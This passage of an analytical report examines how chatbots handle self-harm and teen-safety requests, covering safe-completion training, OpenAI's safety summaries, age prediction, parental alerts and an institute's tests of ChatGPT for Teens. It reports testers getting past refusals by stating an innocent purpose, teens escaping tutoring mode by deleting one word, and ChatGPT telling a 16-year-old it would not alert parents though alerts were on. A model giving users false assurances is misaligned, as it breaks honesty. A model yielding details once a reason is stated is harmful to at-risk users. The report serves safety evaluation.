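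The researchers gave each model about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, four times each, and sorted the requests by apparent intent into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning unclear. The dual-use requests are the closest in the study to risky requests in mild words. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for the other two groups, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

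Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, rose a little for benign and unclear requests and by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of the larger rise comes from the scale itself. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores at least 2, so a model trained to add such advice was bound to score higher. The researchers also scored helpfulness only for replies that were rated safe.

They then had three to five reviewers compare the replies to each of 2,000 requests about illegal activity. The reviewers did not know which model had written a reply and did not see OpenAI's policy.

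| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: reply was safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: reply was the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply was safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: reply was the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers' ratings are better evidence than the automated scores, because the reviewers were not applying the rules that OpenAI had trained the model to follow. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

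The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 requests related to biological harm, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A refusal-trained model that misreads a request may answer it in full, while a model that aims for a general answer tends to include only slightly too much detail when it misjudges.

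The tests covered illegal activity, sexual content, hate and private information, but not self-harm. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did include it. Its models first summarise the answer they would give, in reasoning the user doesn't see, then check that summary against safety policies before replying. This helps because the answer usually makes clear what was being asked for, even when a disguised request looks innocent. Cao and colleagues included 524 self-harm examples with supportive replies among about 80,000 training examples, and found that even this small number was enough for the models to learn the pattern. However, their disguised requests were jailbreaks, which people in distress seldom write.

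### Why a new purpose gains the user less

Under refusal training, a model can refuse a request when the user gives an unacceptable purpose, then answer it in full when the user gives an acceptable one. If the model judges only its own reply, the user's reason makes no difference, because it doesn't change how dangerous a detail is. A novelist, a nurse and a person in crisis all get the same general help, and none of them can get more by inventing a reason.

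Since rewording takes users almost no effort, the developer has to reduce what they gain from it. In the retry model, the pass rate would then stay near its first value even when the user changed the purpose.

GPT-5 did not fully achieve this. In the test by Stamatis and colleagues, a stated purpose still made its replies about eating disorders harmful more often. The graders score only the replies that come up in training, and a model can still learn that a stated purpose makes more detail acceptable.

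Honest users also lose out, because the nurse who truthfully explains that she needs a figure for work gets no more information than anyone else. A developer who wants the model to tell her more has to train it to take her explanation into account, and then other people can use the same explanation.

A more serious weakness of judging the reply is that it can miss ordinary facts that are dangerous only for a particular person. A plan for losing half a kilo a week is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could make an eating disorder worse. A grader who saw only the plan would pass it. Kempermann and colleagues found the same problem with answers about health and finance. Replies that would each pass on their own can also add up to something harmful over a conversation.

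OpenAI wrote the rule about stated intentions for people who threaten others, and refusing them is reasonable. If a developer extended the rule to self-harm, its model would refuse people because they said they were suicidal. That would discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, which is the best sign a model has of who is in danger.

### Four replies to the same question

Suppose a user asks how far someone can exceed the packet limit for a common medicine before it becomes dangerous. A woman who has just realised that she took her evening dose twice could ask this in exactly the same words as someone thinking about suicide.

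| Reply | At-risk user | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, with a crisis line | Gets no figure, but may feel turned away and ask elsewhere | Gets no help with a possible emergency |
| Full answer, with the figure | Gets information that could help them hurt themselves | Gets what she asked for, though a general figure may not apply to her |
| Clarifying question about why they are asking | Can say how they are, or invent a reason | Has to explain herself before getting any help |
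| Partial help: keep to the packet, call a poisons service now if anyone has taken more, and support for anyone thinking of hurting themselves | Gets no figure and is offered help | Learns what to do next |

The refusal is safest if the conversation ends there, but the user may keep asking. The full answer is the worst choice for the at-risk user, and it may not be the best for the woman who took two doses. The dangerous dose can depend on her weight, her health and her other medicines, and a figure that seemed reassuring might stop her from calling anyone.

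Partial help suits both of them because it addresses what each needs rather than the literal question. It is less helpful to someone like a pharmacy student, who needs the figure itself and will have to look it up in a textbook. That is a small inconvenience for a fact in any reference book, but a larger one where a chatbot is the only convenient source. Most users would probably accept partial help, since Zheng and colleagues found that people react much better to general information than to a flat refusal.

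Asking a clarifying question is attractive because a good doctor would ask one. The objection is that it teaches people what to say, especially if the question lists acceptable reasons, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Adam Raine.

Unlike a refusal, a question also invites a reply. In an invented example, 90% of at-risk users answer the question, 60% of those give an acceptable reason, and the model then supplies the figure, so 54% get it on their second message. If a model accepts any plausible reason, the share of people who succeed on the second attempt equals the share who can think of one.

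The objection is strongest when the right answer would get the user the dangerous detail, and much weaker when the answer affects only what kind of help comes next. The model could ask "What's happened?" and use the reply to choose between poisons advice and a conversation about how the person is feeling, withholding the figure in either case. The user then has little reason to lie. An open question also doesn't suggest which answer is expected, unlike many of the questions in Rose McCabe's recordings.

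The best reply here is probably partial help followed by an open question. The help should come first, because someone who has taken too much medicine should not have to answer a question before learning that she needs to call for help.

OpenAI's published method does not obviously encourage clarifying questions. They are not among the kinds of reply that Yuan and colleagues trained the model to choose from. The graders also score one reply at a time, so a question gets credit for any help it contains but not for leading to a better answer later in the conversation. A developer who wanted more good questions would have to reward the whole exchange.

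### What recent system cards report

Later updates to GPT-5 covered the subject the safe-completion study left out. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update launched in October 2025, and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of what it wanted. In difficult conversations where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, according to OpenAI's own automated grading.

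OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental caveats. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations based on real use, without the extra safeguards in its products, so the gains should come from the model itself.

OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18. With these users, Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol on eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The stricter limits partly solve the problem of the diet plan, because a reply that is acceptable for an adult can be unacceptable for a teenager. They don't help an adult with an eating disorder who hasn't mentioned it.

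Anthropic's recent models rarely refuse harmless requests, and their reported weaknesses are mostly in being too permissive. Claude Fable 5 had very low over-refusal but got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt in its own app, and said it was working on a fix in training. A fix in training matters because other companies that build products on the model may not use the same system prompt.

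Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent Claude models. However, Anthropic found its replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway. The model was right to give partial help, but it didn't leave enough out. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

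These results do not prove that fewer refusals caused the other failures, because the models differ in many other ways. They also do not isolate the effect of wording. To show that effect, a developer would have to publish how often a model's answer changes when an ordinary user asks for the same thing in milder words.

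## Using earlier conversations, outside checks and other people

Training cannot help a model tell a novelist from a suicidal teenager if both send the same question and the model has no other information. A developer can give the model more information by keeping track of earlier messages or checking facts such as the user's age. The developer can also involve another person.

Earlier messages in the same conversation should be the easiest of these to use, but OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The company also said that its filters had let through some content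 they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was.

Most conversations are short. OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But The Decoder reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, so even 1% would be a million teenagers.

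### How safety summaries work

A user can also start a new conversation, where a chatbot with no memory would treat a reworded question as a first attempt. To address this problem, OpenAI announced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short, factual notes about things in earlier conversations that could matter in rare, high-risk situations.

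When a conversation contains signs of suicide risk, self-harm or danger to others, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a note, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. If the user later raises something relevant to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT takes the note into account and can withhold details, try to calm the situation or suggest safer alternatives where it might otherwise have answered in full. The notes are not meant for personalising ordinary replies.

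Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they have thought about ending their life. On Wednesday they start a new conversation and ask a question for a novel. The question looks like any other novelist's unless ChatGPT has a note of what they said on Monday. In the Bayes example, that kind of disclosure was much better evidence of risk than rewording.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much context might be relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI did not publish the resulting rules or the retention period. Its announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a note.

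OpenAI reported these improvements in safe replies on tests designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company did not publish the absolute rates, so the size of the remaining problem is unknown. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share could have gone from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The starting share could not have been above 67%, because a 50% increase would then take it past 100%.

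OpenAI had been more open the previous autumn, when *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also estimated that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A score of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the 2026 tests must have been harder or measured something different, and readers cannot combine the two sets of results into a trend.

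OpenAI also assessed the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, in which they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a note that recorded a song lyric as a suicide plan could affect conversations for as long as OpenAI kept it. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes seldom make ChatGPT needlessly cautious.

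Safety summaries can help only if the person has already revealed something and keeps using the same service. Their stated scope is limited to self-harm and harm to others, so it excludes a user who has described an eating disorder and later asks for a diet plan.

### Predicting a user's age

Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up automatically get stricter limits on content such as depictions of self-harm, dangerous challenges and unhealthy dieting. To find those who don't, OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, how it is used and the age the user gave. OpenAI says it applies the stricter limits when it is unsure.

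An adult whom the model wrongly classifies as a teenager can correct the error with a live selfie or a government ID. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an outside company called Persona runs the check and deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the image.

An ID check provides independent verification, which few other chatbot safeguards do. However, people face it mainly when they want to leave teen mode. It therefore corrects the error of classing an adult as a teenager but not the reverse, because a 15-year-old whom the model has classed as an adult has no reason to prove their age.

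The uncorrected error may be common. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder. At that rate, about 12 million out of 100 million teenagers would go without the extra protections. The figure dates from OpenAI's internal debate over a planned adult mode, and the system may have improved since.

Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and objected to giving more personal details to get out. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often this happens. If it affected 5% of OpenAI's roughly 900 million adult users, that would be 45 million people.

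### Human reviewers

Safety summaries and age settings change only ChatGPT's replies. For more serious cases, automated systems flag possible threats or policy breaches, and trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The staff can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user, who can appeal.

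OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The distinction makes sense because a police visit could harm users at risk of self-harm.

The main difficulty is the number of conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. A detector that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.35 million people correctly and 10 million wrongly.

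No small team could read 11 million conversations a week. OpenAI can have reviewers read only the most alarming ones, but then more people in danger go unnoticed. It wrote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the risky conversations.

Reviewers will also make mistakes. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a stranger's risk from a transcript is probably no easier.

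### Telling a parent or a friend

A parent who has linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects possible acute distress. The alert arrives by email, text message or push notification and does not give the parent access to the conversation. OpenAI originally sent these alerts for suicide, self-harm and violence, and added eating disorders in September 2026. It says it has committed to sending them within an hour.

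OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users choose one adult as their contact, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A reviewer then decides whether to send a notice, ideally within an hour. The notice says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but leaves out what the user wrote.

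This design tells the user before anyone else, which is good because it gives them a chance to speak for themselves. But it also gives them time to take back what they said, which may sway the reviewer. OpenAI admits that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". It has not published how often notices are mistaken, or how often reviewers decide against sending one that was needed.

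Both features require someone to act before the crisis. A teenager whose parents never link an account gets no parental alerts, and an isolated adult may have nobody to nominate. The research arm of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for families, wrote in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

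### The October 2026 tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI combined its protections for 13- to 17-year-olds in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, on 7 October. It had sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked.

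To find out what triggers a parental alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages, each linked to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm, restricted eating or purging. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures. Some of the invented teenagers also reworded refused requests by giving an innocent purpose or asking about a related, milder subject. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

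Alerts did arrive for two accounts that the institute had used for weeks, each registered to a 13-year-old:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

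The alerts after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as the testers continued on the same subjects. News reports, including Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), focused on the ratio of two alerts to 450 prompts. That ratio makes the system look worse than it was, because the prompts covered many conditions and no parent needs 251 alerts. But a parent who received one alert and then nothing for weeks might reasonably conclude that the danger had passed.

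ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. OpenAI had told the institute during a review of the draft that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It then added this requirement to its help pages. An OpenAI representative quoted by Tech Times UK said the company uses the time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it does not connect a teenager to the wrong adult.

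The institute checked its accounts, found that testers had linked some for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusions. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media gets funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though that would give it a reason to be lenient rather than harsh.

OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts, since the institute did not report how many accounts had passed three hours. It does not explain the missing alerts from accounts that had, or the alert that took three days. It also means that a parent who links an account on the night they become worried will receive no alerts for the first few hours.

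The institute instead thinks that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. This is possible but unproven, because the accounts that produced alerts were also on paid plans and had been linked for much longer, while the new ones were free. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day, and compare them with accounts that had months of ordinary homework on them. If the institute is right, a teenager who has only used ChatGPT for schoolwork would be poorly protected the first time they disclosed a crisis.

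Faster alerts are possible. When the institute tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. But those apps have far fewer users, and people who join them expect that kind of attention.

The assessment also covered ChatGPT's replies. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table shows the results for the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource.

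| Share of replies that | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

For suicide and self-harm, the share that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one.

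The loss of questions may be the most important change. Before the launch, ChatGPT often asked whether the user was safe or had symptoms that needed urgent care, and the answers could have helped it judge the danger. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so teen mode may not have caused any of these differences. The institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies.

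ChatGPT generally refused to give self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. Its main failures were in recognising a crisis and trying to connect the teenager with help.

A tester described symptoms of psychosis to ChatGPT, then said it had been a joke and asked it to forget them. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. A doctor would not normally erase the notes when a patient takes back a disclosure. OpenAI's safety summaries are separate from ordinary memory, but the company designed them for self-harm and harm to others, so they may not have recorded the symptoms.

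Age prediction did no better in a test of ChatGPT. Testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They discussed middle school and puberty, and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT mentioned this age in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, but a user's statement that they are 13 should be enough to switch the account.

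The homework safeguards were even easier to get round. A parent can set hours during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting one word from the message box. ChatGPT then completed every assignment. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* quotes OpenAI's warning, made when it introduced parental controls, that guardrails "can be bypassed if someone is intentionally trying to get around them".

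### What Anthropic, Google and Character.AI do

Anthropic limits its consumer app to adults. In December 2025 it said that it flags accounts whose users say they are under 18 and disables those it confirms belong to minors. It also described a classifier that scans for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner pointing to crisis services. The user still decides whether to seek help, so a false alarm does little harm, but nobody else learns of the danger.

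Google lets teenagers use Gemini, and in 2025 it began allowing children under 13 to use it if their parents manage their accounts through Family Link, its parental control service. Parents can switch Gemini off, and Google tells them when their child first uses it. OpenAI's alerts, by contrast, are meant to warn parents of danger.

Character.AI has gone furthest in excluding teenagers. It first offered parents a weekly report showing how long their teenager used the app and which characters they talked to, but not the content of the chats. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban avoids having to decide which teenage conversations are dangerous, but it works only if the company identifies teenagers correctly.

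A company has to detect a crisis before it can respond to it. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. The assessment is a year old and covered earlier models.

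### What carries over from medicine

Most of these measures have a medical counterpart, but the conditions that help it work in medicine are often missing.

| Medical countermeasure | Chatbot equivalent | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a customer's identity, weight or records | Age check with a selfie or ID | An account is not an identity: several people can share one, and one person can open several |
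| Prescription database shared between prescribers | Safety summaries | Each company has only its own conversations, and no record is shared between companies |
| Smaller packs of painkillers | Safe completion, which leaves out dangerous detail | Information cannot be rationed like tablets, because a user can keep an answer and reuse it |
| Prescription-only supply | Refusal | Search engines and open models remain available |
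| Asking about suicidal thoughts | Clarifying question | The user can close the chat, and nobody may follow up |
| Safety plan with named people to call | Trusted contact or parental alert | The contact receives little detail and may be far away |

Pharmacies have to report each sale of a controlled drug, but chatbot companies have no duty to share conversations with their competitors, and few users would want them to. A list of someone's opioid prescriptions is sensitive, but a shared record of what they had written about wanting to die would be far more sensitive. People can also download an open model and run it on their own computers without keeping or reporting any record.

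The limit on information is also stricter than the table suggests. Someone who buys one small pack of tablets has only that pack, but someone who receives two harmless-looking partial answers may be able to combine them into a dangerous one, and can share the result with any number of people.

The chatbot measures can still help. A refusal or a change of subject may delay someone, as smaller packs of paracetamol probably did. A chatbot that has spent months becoming someone's confidant, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine, also differs from a search engine. Even if the same facts are available elsewhere, a chatbot can avoid adding encouragement or advice fitted to the person.

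### Privacy, false alarms and silence

A note that someone has considered suicide is among the most sensitive records a company can keep, and the user may not know it exists. OpenAI says its notes are brief, temporary and reserved for serious danger. Those limits are sensible, but OpenAI has not published how long it keeps the notes, so users have to take the limits on trust. The case for the notes would be stronger if people could read them and challenge mistakes, even if they could not delete them during a crisis.

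Age checks involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI called them "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Having Persona delete the images reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't help adults who object to showing a face or a passport at all and must then accept a chatbot designed for teenagers.

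When a false alarm makes ChatGPT too careful, a novelist gets less detail, but a mistaken message to a parent is much harder to undo. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and OpenAI's identity checks would have confirmed that the father was the right person to notify.

Human reviewers could decide not to send an alert if the teenager had mentioned the abuse, but many teenagers would not mention it. A better remedy would be to let teenagers choose another adult to receive alerts. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring this, with parents overseeing the choice.

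Alerts may also lead people to stay silent, as some patients do with clinicians because they fear the consequences. A teenager whose parents receive an alert could unlink the account, which OpenAI allows at any time, or keep using it and avoid the subject. The chatbot would then lose the disclosures that safety summaries and alerts both depend on.

The best reply to this objection is to be honest with users in advance and give them some control, as Trusted Contact does. The institute found ChatGPT doing the opposite on one 16-year-old's account, saying it would not contact the parents although alerts were switched on. A promise like that may encourage a teenager to disclose something once, but if an alert then arrives, the teenager has good reason never to trust the chatbot again.

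Stricter safeguards may also drive people to less careful services, much as opioid restrictions may have driven some patients to heroin. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) makes a related argument against excluding teenagers. It compares a ban to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they turned 18, and argues for access with protections.

It is also reasonable for the institute to demand that OpenAI suspend teenagers' access until independent tests confirm that the protections work, but teenagers could still use other chatbots in the meantime. Rules that apply to every provider, such as California's companion chatbot law, give teenagers less reason to switch, though they cannot affect a model running on someone's own computer.

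A company can also give users less reason to leave by offering useful partial help and telling them who might hear about the conversation, rather than refusing and sending an unexplained alert. So it makes sense to use safety summaries widely, because they only change how ChatGPT replies, and to keep alerts for cases where a reviewer believes someone is in serious danger.
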